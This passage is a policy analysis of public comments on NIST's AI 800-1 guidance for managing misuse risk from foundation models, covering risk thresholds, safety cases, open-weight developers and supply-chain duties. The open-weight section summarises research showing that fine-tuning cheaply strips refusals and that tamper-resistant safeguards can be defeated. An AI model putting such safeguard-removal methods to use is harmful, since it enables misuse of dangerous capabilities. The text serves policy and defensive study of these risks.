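Koessler and colleagues point out that companies have strong incentives to argue in hindsight that a risk is acceptable. Setting a risk threshold in advance makes that harder, but it also gives a company more reason to estimate the risk as low, and the uncertainty makes a low estimate easy to defend. As one remedy, Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting the estimate among several people. For a biological weapon, different assessors would judge how much the model helps with coming up with the idea, with acquiring the agent, and with producing, formulating and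 releasing it.

Other industries use risk thresholds to make such decisions. In U.S. aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per hour of flight. Aviation has good statistics to support such a figure, but AI developers have no comparable data. The Federation of American Scientists noted that even after testing how much AI helped human participants with biological tasks, OpenAI found it difficult to translate the results into a meaningful risk threshold.

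The UK nuclear industry uses two risk thresholds, a more flexible approach that might suit AI better than a single limit. A yearly risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. In between, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. An AI developer with an uncertain estimate could likewise respond to a result between two thresholds by running more tests or notifying its board, instead of having to choose between release and cancellation based on one number.

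### Safety cases

Schuett and colleagues wanted developers to write a safety case before releasing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Operators of nuclear plants and makers of aircraft and self-driving cars already write them.

The first draft already covered most of what goes into a safety case, such as threat profiles, tests and safeguards. But a developer could complete every practice without explaining why the results, taken together, made release acceptable. A safety case would require that explanation, and readers could check it for gaps. Schuett and colleagues proposed adding to Practice 5.3 that developers release their most capable models only after a safety case has passed internal review, "with external input where appropriate".

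They expected early safety cases to be simple. A company would argue that any model within its capability thresholds poses no unacceptable risk, and that this model is within them. Tests can support the second claim, but the first depends on whether the company set its thresholds in the right place. That is the hardest question, and a company could reuse the same weak answer for every release. Such a safety case would be most useful if someone outside the company examined the thresholds.

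### Requests for firmer limits

MIRI (2024) argued that developers should not be the only ones to set their risk thresholds, and that qualified third parties should ideally set or approve them. It also wanted the thresholds to be numerical, such as a promise not to deploy a model if this would create more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing over 1,000 deaths.

That example is looser than it may sound. MIRI suggested borrowing limits from other high-stakes industries. Koessler and colleagues report that when companies transport dangerous substances, British safety authorities consider even a one in 10,000 yearly chance of 1,000 deaths unacceptable. The example also sets the same limit for a disaster that kills 1,001 people as for one that kills ten million. Regulators more often set several limits, lowering the permitted probability as the death toll rises.

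MIRI agreed with Schuett and colleagues that nobody has a good way to tell whether a model has crossed a limit stated as a probability. It therefore asked for an independently assessed safety case for the most severe risks, and warned that companies might otherwise use unprincipled arguments to claim they were within their thresholds. It also asked for red lines under Practice 2.1, meaning firm commitments to halt development or limit deployment if a model reaches certain results on specific tests.

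In its first letter, the Center for AI Policy viewed the draft more favourably. It cited the risk thresholds and the protections for whistleblowers and outside researchers as evidence that NIST had drawn on the latest safety research. It mainly asked for refinements, including clarifying who should receive each document and adding a roadmap that shows when to carry out each practice. Like MIRI, it also wanted similar guidance on misalignment.

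The Federation of American Scientists asked NIST to add halting development to Practice 2.2, which advised developers only to plan to "adjust" their strategies if misuse risk became unacceptable before protections were ready. The draft already used the stronger phrase "adjust or halt" for cases where a model might be stolen. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, its general guide to AI risks, also called for development to cease in the most dangerous cases. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies had promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds.

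It also asked for criteria for deciding when a risk has become unmanageable, based on how severe and likely the harm is and whether protections are feasible. RAND's *A Response to NIST AI 800-1* (2024) similarly said that developers need more specific recommendations on risk thresholds. These requests are hard to reconcile with the advice of Schuett and colleagues, who wanted the institute to tone down its instructions on setting such thresholds because no best practice exists. They suggested offering several methods instead: adapting limits from other industries, weighing harms against benefits, surveying people, or looking at the risks people already accept in daily life.

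### Weighing benefits

Other commenters worried that strict limits would keep useful models off the market. SIIA asked the institute to weigh what each recommendation would achieve against its effect on innovation. It warned that overly stringent recommendations could stifle innovation in the long run, especially among open-source developers. TechFreedom's *NIST Draft Guidance Inherently Hostile to Open Source AI Models* repeats Jung's complaint about how the guidance treats open models.

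The first draft let a developer tolerate more risk from a more beneficial model, but the institute did not explain how to weigh the benefits against the risks. Koessler and colleagues describe one method from shipping. Maritime regulators calculated how much economic benefit aviation, which has an excellent safety record, produced for each death, and then applied the same ratio to ships. They measured benefit by company revenue, which would work badly for AI because revenue doesn't capture much of the value of, for example, a scientific discovery. Revenue also goes to the company while strangers bear most of the risk, which is a good reason not to let the company make that judgment alone.

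### What the second draft changed

The U.S. AI Safety Institute rewrote Practice 2.1 completely and softened most of the wording about stopping.

| Subject | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| Practice 2.1 | Identify a level of misuse risk that the organisation considers unacceptable | Match expected capabilities with appropriate protections |
| Suggested record for Practice 2.1 | The thresholds | The criteria for choosing protections, and why the protections are adequate |
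| Risk of theft | Compare predicted risk with the organisation's tolerance before development, and adjust or halt until it is within the limit | Build a model that relies on secrecy only if the risk of theft is low enough, and adjust or halt if that risk rises |
| Last resort among the example safeguards | Do not develop the model | Delay its development |
| Release when risk is too high | Modify, delay or cancel | Modify or delay |
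| Benefits | Weigh them against misuse risks when setting thresholds | Weigh the costs and benefits of protections, and revise plans if the model's expected benefits increase |

The new Practice 2.1 is close to what Schuett and colleagues wanted, and more workable. A developer that expects its model to help novices with laboratory work can decide which filters, access rules and security measures that ability requires without first estimating the yearly probability of an epidemic. The institute also asked developers to present evidence that their protections are adequate, which is part of what a safety case would contain, although none of the practices calls for a full one.

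But the institute adopted only half of the proposal. Schuett and colleagues wanted risk thresholds to remain as the basis for capability thresholds, and developers to proceed only if a model lacked the dangerous capability or had adequate protections. In the second draft, a developer matches capabilities with protections but no longer has to name a level of risk that would make the protections inadequate. The institute still refers to organisations' "risk tolerances", and suggests recording that each release was within them, but it does not recommend that developers decide what their tolerances are. A company could therefore set its tolerance after seeing its test results. In its second letter, the Center for AI Policy asked NIST to recommend that companies determine unacceptable levels of risk before they measure the risk.

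The loss of "cancel" and "do not develop" probably matters in practice, because a company planning a delay expects to release the model eventually, and pressure to do so grows as the delay gets longer. In principle it matters less than it appears to, because a developer that delays a model until it is safe enough, and never finds adequate protections, will never release it. The institute also dropped its advice to plan for misuse risk becoming unacceptable before protections are ready. It now advises developers to prepare to adjust their plans "as necessary", which is weaker than the wording the Federation of American Scientists had already found too weak.

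The advice on theft is the main exception. In the first draft, the institute devoted a whole practice to comparing the risk of theft with the developer's limits before development. That comparison is now one of five recommendations about security, but its text still includes the word "halt".

The second draft is thus more workable but weaker. The institute could have kept the new method and restored most of the lost strength by also recommending that developers state in advance, for each dangerous capability, the level at which none of their available protections would be enough.

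### Capability thresholds in 2026

Capability thresholds were already common among leading companies when NIST wrote the first draft. In June 2024, Koessler and colleagues counted three companies with published policies based on them: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At the Seoul summit, 16 companies committed to setting thresholds of some kind. By 2026, capability thresholds were the usual method in company frameworks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also calls for developers of the most advanced models to define risk levels by what a model can do, and allows them to add risk estimates.

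One criticism is that the thresholds are often vague. Companies tend to describe them with words such as "severe" rather than measurable conditions, so two people could look at the same test results and disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Koessler and colleagues also objected in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to a catastrophe and paid little attention to how likely that was. This can make a threshold too strict when few attackers could use the capability or when society has good defences. They added that companies that set capability thresholds without a common measure of risk may tolerate far more danger in one area than in another. For example, a company might hold back a model that adds slightly to the risk of biological attacks and release one that adds much more to the harm from cybercrime, without noticing the difference.

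## Burdens on open-weight and small developers

The U.S. AI Safety Institute assumed in much of its first draft that developers would still control their models after release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct its mistake if it set a capability threshold too high, but a developer that has published the weights has lost most of this control. Supporters of open-source AI objected that the guidance suited only a few large companies. Other commenters thought that developers planning to publish weights should do more before release than those that keep control of their models.

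### Controls that end when the weights are public

In Objective 3, the institute asked developers to assess who might steal a model's weights, compare the risk of theft with their own limits, and maintain enough security to prevent it. Theft is not a concern once anyone can download the weights for free, but security can still matter before publication, because someone might steal a model before tests show that it is too dangerous to publish.

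Under Practice 6.1, a developer monitors its APIs, websites and other distribution channels for misuse. But when people run a downloaded model on their own computers, their requests never reach the developer. The developer could add software that reports how the model is used, but users could remove it. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, warned in its comments on the first draft that people would probably see this data collection as a violation of privacy.

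If monitoring reveals misuse, Practice 6.2 and Appendix B suggest restricting access to the model, returning to an earlier version or discontinuing it. An open-weight developer can delete the model's download page, but existing copies keep working and their owners can share them. The developer can also publish a safer version, but someone misusing the old one has no reason to switch.

The institute also suggested starting with a small audience and limiting use to people and settings that pose less risk. This works only until the model's weights are published. After that, a licence can forbid harmful uses, but someone planning a biological attack is unlikely to obey it.

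Safeguards against dangerous requests become much weaker too. Software that screens requests is separate from the model, so anyone running the model can leave it out. Refusals are trained into the model itself, but further training can remove them. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) reports doing this to one of Meta's open-weight models for less than $200. Afterwards, the model refused fewer than 1% of the harmful requests in two standard tests.

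The U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledged these limits in the first draft. It warned in Practice 5.1 that sharing weights can greatly reduce a developer's options for monitoring and responding to misuse. In Practice 6.1, it suggested that developers of open-weight models consider other ways to look for patterns of malicious behaviour, but it didn't name any. In Practice 6.2, it advised developers who can't reduce access to a model to plan how incidents will affect their future models. This may make later models safer, but it doesn't address misuse of the model already in use.

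### Whether open source was an afterthought

Ball (2024), in *Comment on NIST/AISI AI 800-1*, wrote that the first draft treated open-source AI as "something of an inconvenient afterthought". Ball was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University and wrote in a personal capacity. Ball acknowledged that the AI Safety Institute had not explicitly opposed open models, but argued that their developers could not possibly comply with several of its recommendations.

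Ball's best evidence was a count of the 14 example safeguards in Appendix B. By that count, nine were incompatible with open-source AI, one seemed to advise against it, and four applied before release. The count is slightly harsh, because at least three of the nine are possible until the weights are public. A developer can limit its staff's access to the weights, restrict a particularly dangerous model to the people building it, and try the model with a small audience. But Ball's main point holds, because an open-weight developer could not enforce any of the 14 safeguards after release.

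Ball's further argument that Objective 3 treats publishing the weights as a failure goes too far. The institute asked developers to prevent theft only "where doing so is necessary to manage misuse risk", and its advice not to build a model until it was secure applied only to models that rely on secrecy. But these conditions were easy to miss because the objective's title did not mention them.

The letter's argument from experience is weaker. Ball wrote that powerful open models had been available throughout the institute's existence without being the decisive cause of any major security incident. But the institute was less than a year old at the time, and a good record for those models is little evidence that more capable ones would be safe. Ball also pointed out that, on the same day as the draft, NIST released a model evaluation tool that works only on open models. That is good evidence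 that open models help safety research, but they can also be useful to attackers.

Mozilla wrote that the guidance doesn't suit open projects because NIST had assumed that a developer is a single organisation that builds one model after another and remembers what it learned from each. Other people often copy an open model, change it, combine it with parts from elsewhere and publish the result under a new name, and the original developer may never find out.

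Some basic terms in the guidance are hard to apply to open projects. Objective 5 is about managing risk before deployment, but an open project may publish its weights throughout development, so it has no obvious moment of deployment. A sensible answer would be to treat the first publication of any weights as a deployment and repeat the tests whenever the project publishes a much more capable version. Mozilla also asked how a project without a traditional organisation would decide how much risk to tolerate. The institute has not answered that question in either draft, and it is difficult because volunteers may disagree and any of them may be able to publish a copy.

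Among other remedies, Mozilla proposed a scale of access, from a chat website to a full download, that described the risks of each level. The institute had already made a start on this in Practice 4.2, where it asked developers to find the lowest level of access at which a red team could succeed. A published scale would have made the advice easier to use, especially for developers choosing between offering an API and a download.

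Mozilla also suggested defining misuse as a violation of a model's licence or terms of service. This would be a mistake because, as Mozilla itself noted, open models generally have permissive licences, so few uses of them would count as misuse. Two people could plan the same attack with equally capable models, and only the one whose licence prohibited it would have misused a model.

The AI Alliance complained that the draft's advice on withdrawing, monitoring and moderating models conflicts with the nature of open models, which get much of their value from having no central control. It added that following the advice would involve developers in running other people's businesses. It also proposed changes to each objective.

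| Objective | What the AI Alliance proposed | Related text in the second draft |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify risk | Concentrate on the most significant risks, in areas that NIST names | Appendices on chemical, biological and cyber misuse |
| 2. Plan | Use collaborative, adaptable plans, and let developers focus on the risks they are best placed to reduce | Protections matched to capabilities, with no separate advice for open projects |
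| 3. Prevent theft | Ask for secrecy only for proprietary models, when theft is a significant risk and nothing else would manage it | "If necessary" added to the title |
| 4. Measure risk | Provide a framework for measuring misuse | New appendix on types of measurement |
| 5. Reduce risk before release | Red-team the model, fine-tune it for safety, and give other developers user guides and safety tools | Red-teaming and safety training kept |
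| 6. Respond to misuse | Collect reports of harmful outputs, encourage people to report flaws, and commit to fixing them | Feedback mechanism added; rewards for reporting flaws kept |
| 7. Disclose | Accept different methods for different models | Documentation lists described as examples |

Most of these proposals are practical, and several cost little. Under Objective 5, the coalition accepted that open-weight developers are responsible for testing their models and making them safer before release. Fine-tuning a model for safety mainly protects people who use it as published, but the guidance is about deliberate misuse, and a determined attacker can retrain the model. User guides likewise help honest companies avoid mistakes but won't stop anyone who wants to cause harm.

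### The case for doing more before release

Schuett and colleagues agreed that NIST should treat open-weight developers differently, but mostly wanted it to ask more of them. They gave three reasons: people can remove the safeguards, the developer can't reverse the release, and it can't keep the model from particular users, such as terrorists or authoritarian governments. They therefore recommended that these developers:

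1. Consider alternatives to publishing the weights.
2. Assess the risks more extensively before publishing a highly capable model.
3. Choose not to publish a model that is more capable than all existing models.

They did not oppose open models in general. They listed benefits such as new research, outside oversight and less concentrated control, and wrote that the conflict between "pro-open" and "anti-open" camps had not been very helpful.

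Their second recommendation follows from their reasons. An open-weight developer has to find serious problems before release, because it can't release the model cautiously and learn from mistakes as a developer that runs its own model can. It should also test the model with the safeguards removed, because some users will remove them. If the model could help a novice make a pathogen once it stops refusing, its refusals don't justify publishing it.

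The third recommendation is simple but sets the limit in the wrong place. A model could be the world's most capable because it excels at translation and mathematics, yet add little to the risk of misuse. A model slightly weaker than the best closed one could be much more useful to criminals, because the closed model's owner blocks their requests. The limit also rises whenever any company builds a better model. Comparing a new model with the best one that attackers can already use without effective safeguards would better reflect the danger that worried Schuett and colleagues.

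Researchers commenting for Stanford HAI took a position between these two sides. They supported the guidelines overall and accepted that some practices, such as monitoring an API, suit some release methods better than others. They wanted the AI Safety Institute to affirm that this difference should not discourage open release unless there is evidence of marginal risk.

The disagreement is mostly about what a developer should do when its tests don't settle how risky a model is. Suppose it finds that its new model is no better at hacking than existing open models, but its biological tests are inconclusive. The Stanford researchers would not want the guidance to discourage it from publishing the model. Schuett and colleagues would want it to investigate further if the model was highly capable. Their answer is better for severe harms, because publishing can't be undone, while waiting delays the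 benefits by some months. The Stanford position is more reasonable for limited harms that are already common, since the developer could spend a long time looking for a small effect.

### Lighter duties for small developers

Mozilla's other main complaint was that the practices would place a disproportionate burden on every developer outside a small group of very large companies. University laboratories, nonprofits, volunteer projects and young companies have less money and fewer staff for threat profiles, red teams and regular reports. Mozilla proposed tiered requirements based on a project's size or impact. It acknowledged that tiers might add risk, but expected more developers to take part if the guidance was realistic.

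The AI Alliance was more worried about developers having to follow many different frameworks. Each one adds costs that may be too high for a small company, though a large one can absorb them, and the uncertainty makes it harder for new companies to plan and attract investors. The Alliance asked NIST to build on existing documents, including NIST's own guidance on generative AI and the safety tests of the industry group MLCommons.

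The guidance burdens fewer developers than these letters suggest, because it covers only large models. Few very small teams train such a model from scratch, and a small team is more likely to adapt someone else's.

Mozilla's two criteria, size and impact, can also conflict. A company with 20 employees might publish a model that makes cyberattacks much easier, and the company's small size would not reduce the harm to victims. Schuett and colleagues made a better proposal, which was to base the tiers on the model's capability, estimated from the computation used to train it. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would follow the most extensive practices. Other developers could write fewer and less detailed threat profiles and would not need a safety case.

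Under that rule, the 30-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would get the lighter treatment. But a very efficiently trained model might be dangerous even below the threshold, so a developer whose tests show a serious danger should move to the stricter tier regardless of how much compute it used to train the model.

They also asked NIST to say which practices are most urgent. This would help small developers at least as much as tiers would, because a team that can follow only some of the guidance needs to know which practices to adopt first.

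In the second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute added that implementation "may vary depending on the size and resources of the developer". It did not create tiers, rank the practices or say which ones a small developer could shorten. The amount of suggested work barely changed, with the number of practices falling from 21 to 20 and the number of suggested records rising from 32 to 36. A small developer can do less, but it has to decide for itself what to leave out and may have to defend the decision later.

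Some of the new advice saves work. The institute suggested sharing threat profiles so that developers don't all have to write their own. In Appendix D, it recommended comparisons with well-studied models, especially for organisations with limited resources, because they take less testing. But as Mozilla pointed out when commenting on the first draft, this method depends on other companies publishing their results.

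### What changed for open weights

The institute changed the text on open weights in many places, mostly by small amounts.

| Subject | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| Title of Objective 3 | Manage the risks of model theft | Protect the model from unauthorized access (if necessary) |
| Opening of Objective 5 | Increase access, for example by releasing weights, only when risk is adequately managed | Base deployment decisions on the available safeguards and how well they work |
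| Effect of sharing weights | Explicit warning in Practice 5.1 about monitoring and response | Warning removed; developers consider who will have access and at what level |
| Monitoring | Consider other mechanisms when people can run the model independently | Work with hosting platforms, adapters, researchers and police to track incidents |
| Planned responses to misuse | Restrict access or strengthen safeguards | Strengthen safeguards or add new ones |
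| Appendix B on weights | "Ensure the level of access to the model's weights is appropriate" | "Release the model in stages", for example through an API before publishing the weights |
| Feedback on open models | None in Appendix B | Learn of incidents and work with hosting platforms on versions intended for misuse |
| Benefits of access to weights | Endnote mentions innovation and research, including safety research | Endnote removed |
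| Definition of a distribution channel | Includes public release of weights | Also names open-source repositories |
| Developer's size and resources | Not mentioned | Implementation may vary |

The change to Objective 3 clarifies the wording more than it changes policy, since the first draft already limited the advice to cases where preventing theft was necessary. The institute also distinguished unauthorized access, such as breaking into a company's servers to copy a model, from unauthorized use, such as violating the terms of service of a model that one may legitimately use. Objective 3 doesn't cover unauthorized use. Mozilla had disliked the term "model theft" and wanted a new definition based on licence violations, but the institute did not adopt one.

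NIST took a step backwards by removing the warning from Practice 5.1. The warning stated a fact that every developer needs when choosing how to release a model, and that fact had not changed. It did not tell anyone to keep a model closed. NIST kept a similar statement in Appendix B, which advises developers to consider that once weights are widely available, their options to "roll back or prevent its further sharing and modification are severely limited". Experienced developers already know this, but new ones might not, and they are less likely to find it among 20 example measures at the back.

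The institute also removed the endnote that recommended balancing limits on access to model weights against the benefits of access. The AI Alliance, Mozilla and Ball had all asked it to recognise the value of open models. The second draft places fewer obstacles in the way of open release, but discusses its benefits even less than the first did.

Releasing a model through an API first is the most useful addition, because the developer can watch what people try to do and fix problems while it still controls the model. But API users face the developer's safeguards, so their behaviour doesn't show what others will do after removing those safeguards. Running a large model for the public is also expensive, and a small developer might need a cloud company to do it.

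Ball's count is more favorable to open-weight developers in the second draft. Roughly 11 of its 20 example measures are available to a developer that intends to publish its weights, compared with four of 14 in the first draft by the same standard. The 11 include four ways to improve training, the feedback mechanism, the API stage and three kinds of collaboration on protections outside the model, such as checks on orders of synthetic DNA. Of the rest, eight require continuing control of the model or apply only before publication, and one is the warning that release is hard to reverse.

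The new appendices still mostly describe closed models. In Appendix D, the institute wrote that basic API restrictions and checks on users can manage many chemical and biological risks, and it based its levels of protection on who may use each ability. An open-weight developer can't verify the identity of everyone who copies the weights, and the institute did not explain what such a developer should do if its model has an ability that calls for these checks. The developer's remaining choices are to keep the ability out of the model, make it hard to restore, or not publish the weights.

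NIST did suggest in Appendix E that developers look for signs of misuse in online forums, news reports and cybersecurity advisories, which any developer can do however it releases its models. This will miss most incidents, because attackers rarely disclose which model they used, but it requires few resources and can inform decisions about the next model.

### Removing dangerous abilities before release

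A developer that wants to publish its weights can try to keep a dangerous ability out of the model by removing material about it from the training data. In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a company removes material on cyberattacks. Its previous model scored 30% on a hacking test. The new model scores 80%, and would have scored 90% without the filtering.

Filtering doubles the share of tasks the model fails, from 10% to 20%. But the model's score still rises by 50 percentage points over the previous model's, compared with 60 without filtering, so the company has removed only a sixth of the improvement. Someone planning an attack would still much prefer the new model to the previous one.

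An effect this modest is plausible because hacking depends heavily on general programming skill. A developer can filter out instructions for breaking into computers, but filtering out everything that teaches a model how software works would ruin the model for legitimate programmers. Filtering should work better for abilities that depend on specialised facts, such as how to handle a particular pathogen.

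O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues tested this for biology in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch without text related to biological threats, then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of such text, far more than models with safeguards added after training, and performed no worse on unrelated tasks. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so an attacker could get around part of the protection by providing the right documents or connecting the model to a search engine.

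Methods applied after initial training have a less certain record. Ball asked for guidance on safeguards that fine-tuning can't easily undo, citing *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). In that paper, Tamirisa and colleagues trained a model against simulated attempts to remove its protections and reported that it withstood many later attempts. Qi, Wei, Carlini and colleagues re-examined this method and a similar one in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). They found that small changes to the attack could defeat the protections, and warned that durability tests can easily make safeguards look more durable than they are.

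In both drafts, the U.S. AI Safety Institute included one line on training methods that make safeguards harder to remove, but it did not specify how much resistance is enough. It could have suggested a simple test in which a developer, before publishing the weights, fine-tunes a copy on the material it had removed, spending about as much as a likely attacker could afford, and then measures the dangerous ability again. In the hacking example, the 80% score is for the model as the company trained it, and an attacker's version might score higher.

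The institute also did not specify how long the API stage of a staged release should last or what a developer should learn from it before publishing the weights. Two weeks might be enough to notice an obvious flaw, but probably not to learn how criminals use a model, since criminals need time to try it and investigators need time to discover what they did.

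## What other companies in the supply chain should do

The publisher of an open-weight model can't see how people use it, but other companies can often see some of that use. A hosting platform, a website where people publish and download models, can read how an uploader describes a modified copy. An app store can see what an app built on that copy offers customers. The U.S. AI Safety Institute asked almost nothing of these companies in its first draft, but added a section on them to the second after several commenters objected.

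The institute had focused on a model's initial developer because that company does most to determine what the model can do, how people get access to it and which safeguards it has. It made one exception for partners such as a cloud company that leads a model's deployment, saying they had "expanded opportunities and responsibilities" to manage misuse. It wrote that everyone else, including application developers, auditors and government agencies, had an important role but was not the document's focus.

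The draft's practices mentioned other companies in the supply chain mainly as parties for the developer to contact, and the institute gave them no direct advice. Under Practice 6.1, the developer asks companies that distribute its model to monitor for misuse and regularly report what they find. Under Practice 7.1, the developer publishes the steps that companies building on the model should take.

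There are good reasons to start with the developer. In the second draft, the institute added that developers know the most about a model's design and that their early decisions can reduce risk in many later applications. If a developer removes a dangerous ability before release, the companies that build on the model don't each have to block it. But those companies usually know much more than the developer about their customers and what those customers want.

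### How to divide the responsibility

The AI Alliance wanted NIST to consider everyone involved. It described how a company that doesn't build its own model turns someone else's into a finished application:

1. Define the task and its risks, such as how accurate the answers must be.
2. Choose a model, comparing the candidates' performance, fairness and other qualities.
3. Collect and prepare the data needed to adapt it.
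4. Adapt the model, for example by writing prompts, connecting it to a collection of documents or fine-tuning it.
5. Correct its behaviour using feedback from people or other AI systems.
6. Assess the risks, and add safeguards and rules for use.
7. Deploy the application and monitor it.

The original developer's work matters most in the second step, when the company evaluates the model it is about to use. The AI Alliance argued that every step can add or reduce risks, and that different parties carry out these steps whether or not the model is open. It warned that NIST's approach would lead developers to "micromanage" the companies that use their models. It suggested that NIST either cover all of these parties and explain who should assess which risks, or limit developers' duties to the risks they are uniquely placed to reduce.

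The warning exaggerates what the institute had asked for, since a developer that requests monitoring and publishes advice isn't running anyone else's business. The seven steps also describe an honest company that wants a reliable product. In a case of deliberate misuse, the company that adapts the model may be planning the harm itself, in which case it will skip the sixth step. Dividing responsibility helps when an honest company has dishonest customers, but much less when the company itself is dishonest, because then only the developer, the hosting platform, the app store and others around it can act.

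Making developers responsible only for the risks they are uniquely placed to reduce would also leave gaps. The developer of a model and the maker of an app can both block requests for malicious software, so neither is uniquely placed to do it. The developer could leave the job to the app maker, who might assume the model already refuses such requests. It would be safer for both to block them and tell each other what they have done.

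Researchers commenting for Stanford HAI (2024) asked NIST to write similar guidance for other actors, because developers can help reduce risks but are not always best placed to do so. They didn't ask NIST to shorten the developers' list. Separate guidance would give app stores, for example, their own document, but companies with several roles would have more documents to read, which was one of the AI Alliance's complaints about existing frameworks.

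Schuett and colleagues agreed that NIST should keep its focus on initial developers, but wanted it to say more about how they deal with other companies. Downstream developers, who build applications for end users, can raise the risk by making a model more capable or by removing its safeguards. Schuett and colleagues therefore asked NIST to recommend that initial developers:

1. Include the misuse of other companies' applications in their plans for responding to incidents.
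2. Extend the protections for people who report problems to downstream developers.
3. Consider, before each release, whether to restrict how others may change the model.
4. Set up two-way channels with downstream developers for sharing risks and reports of incidents.

The last of these is probably the most useful. An app maker may be the first to notice that its customers have found a way around a model's refusals, but if the model runs on the developer's servers, only the developer can retrain it.

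Schuett and colleagues also pointed out that an AI agent acts through other companies' services, so its written output may not reveal misuse. They suggested that developers work with the companies that provide these services, such as payment processors and operators of robotic laboratories, to monitor what agents do. They also suggested that agents identify themselves to the services they use, so that a laboratory that received a suspicious request could report it to the agent's developer. The institute did not add agent identification to its practices.

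They advised developers to choose responsible compute providers, the companies that rent out computers for training and running models. Another customer using the same hardware may be able to learn a developer's secrets from indirect signs, such as how long a calculation takes. Developers might want a provider to check the identity of customers who carry out large training runs, protect model weights from theft, and keep records that would help investigators trace an incident.

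### Defending the places where attacks land

Researchers at Princeton CITP argued that many of the most effective defences belong at the places attackers target, such as social media platforms and critical software. They wanted developers to help the people who defend these places. For example, a developer could give makers of critical software early access to a new model, so that they can find and fix flaws before attackers use the model to look for them. It could also help social media platforms find automated accounts by giving them a private tool that detects its watermark, a hidden pattern in the text its model generates.

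Fixing a software flaw stops every attacker from exploiting it, including those who use open-weight models or no AI at all, whereas a model's safeguards can stop only people who use that model.

Watermark detection doesn't have this advantage, because it works only on text from models that add the watermark. Suppose (with invented figures) that 600 of a propaganda campaign's 1,000 fake accounts use such a model, and the tool recognises 90% of them, so the platform finds 540. If half of the 600 then switch to an open-weight model without a watermark, the platform finds only 270. The Princeton researchers acknowledged that more sophisticated attackers could use open-weight models, but expected the tool to remain useful against those with fewer resources.

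They also suggested that when releasing a model would add little risk, developers should consider working with these defenders and making society more resilient instead of delaying the release. This is sensible if the defenders can act quickly, but often they can't. In Appendix E, the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggested that developers offer models with strong hacking abilities to verified organisations first, but warned that many organisations are slow to install security updates and that many old systems can no longer receive them. A few weeks of early access would therefore help the maker of a web browser that updates itself more than a hospital with 15-year-old equipment.

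The institute used much less of the argument about social media. It wrote that platforms that host only model output are a potential source of misuse and can share information with others. It didn't suggest that they look for automated accounts or that developers give them detection tools. In Appendix E, it did suggest a visible mark on AI-generated videos of people, which could make them less useful for deception.

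### Eight groups in the second draft

Section 3 of the second draft is about two pages long. In it, the U.S. AI Safety Institute described what eight groups can do about misuse and referred six of them to particular objectives.

| Group | What the institute suggests | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Compute providers, such as cloud companies | Protect model weights with physical and digital security, and work with developers to match the protection to the risk | 3 |
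| Model hosting platforms | Adopt terms of service that reduce misuse, monitor for misuse and report evidence of it | 6 and 7 |
| Model adapters, application developers and deployers | Start from the information the initial developer shares, then manage the risks of their own changes and uses | All if necessary, especially 5 and 6 |
| Distribution platforms, such as app stores | Set terms of service, add safeguards to models that people can run directly on the platform, and monitor and report misuse | 6 and 7 |
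| Outside evaluators and auditors | Evaluate models, help set standards for audits, and find ways to use evidence of real harm in risk assessments | 1, 4, 5 and 6 |
| Academics and other outside researchers | Develop new safeguards, ways to measure risk and ways to manage it | 1, 4 and 5 |
| Government agencies | Study sensitive risks in classified settings, enforce the law, spread information, support outside evaluators and make society more resilient | None |
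| Users and the public | Report misuse to the police, incident databases and companies, and tell companies about flaws in models | None |

The advice to the third group, application makers, is the most valuable. The institute recognised that an application can inherit risks from its underlying model, and that the application maker's decisions can raise or lower those risks. For instance, a company that lets a model send emails automatically creates a risk of mass fraud that the model's developer may never have tested for. Objective 5 is a good place for that company to start, because it covers adding safeguards and then assessing the remaining risk.

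The advice to compute providers covers the theft of a model from a developer that rents computers, but not the misuse of a model by a customer who rents them. The identity checks and records that Schuett and colleagues proposed would have partly addressed this gap. Records would help more than checks on large training runs, because removing a model's refusals takes too little compute to count as a large run.

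Some of the references to objectives also fit these companies badly, because the institute wrote the practices for developers. Practice 6.1, for example, recommends asking distribution channels to monitor for misuse, but a hosting platform is itself a distribution channel. Practice 6.5 recommends paying researchers who find flaws in a model. A platform that hosts thousands of other people's models can't fix those flaws and has little reason to pay researchers to find them.

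### Sharing threat profiles and helping outside defenders

The institute also added recommendations for working with others, including that developers share information about threat profiles with other organisations in the supply chain and with the public, to "develop a joint knowledge base and save resources" (Practice 7.2). Suppose the developer in the hospital example shared its profile of the extortion gang with a company selling a programming assistant. The company could learn which requests to look for, such as repeated questions about moving between computers inside a network, without hiring the same security experts.

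A footnote warns developers against widely distributing classified or highly sensitive material. In Appendix D, the institute suggested that developers could publish their general method and broad categories of attackers, but share detailed profiles of chemical and biological threats only with a small group. A young company building a laboratory assistant might therefore receive only an outline of the dangers most relevant to its product. The institute didn't explain how such a company could join the small group.

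Appendices B and D also encourage developers to work with people who can stop an attack outside the model. For example, DNA synthesis companies make DNA from sequences that customers send them. They can compare orders with sequences from dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. An attacker might use a model to disguise a dangerous order, so the institute suggested that developers help these companies strengthen their screening for such orders.

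An AI tool that designs a sequence could attach a signed certificate recording where the design came from and the user's stated purpose, and the synthesis company could check that nobody has altered it. This could help the company trace a suspicious order, but a user can lie about their purpose, and an attacker can use a tool that issues no certificates. The method would be much stronger if synthesis companies looked more closely at orders without a certificate.

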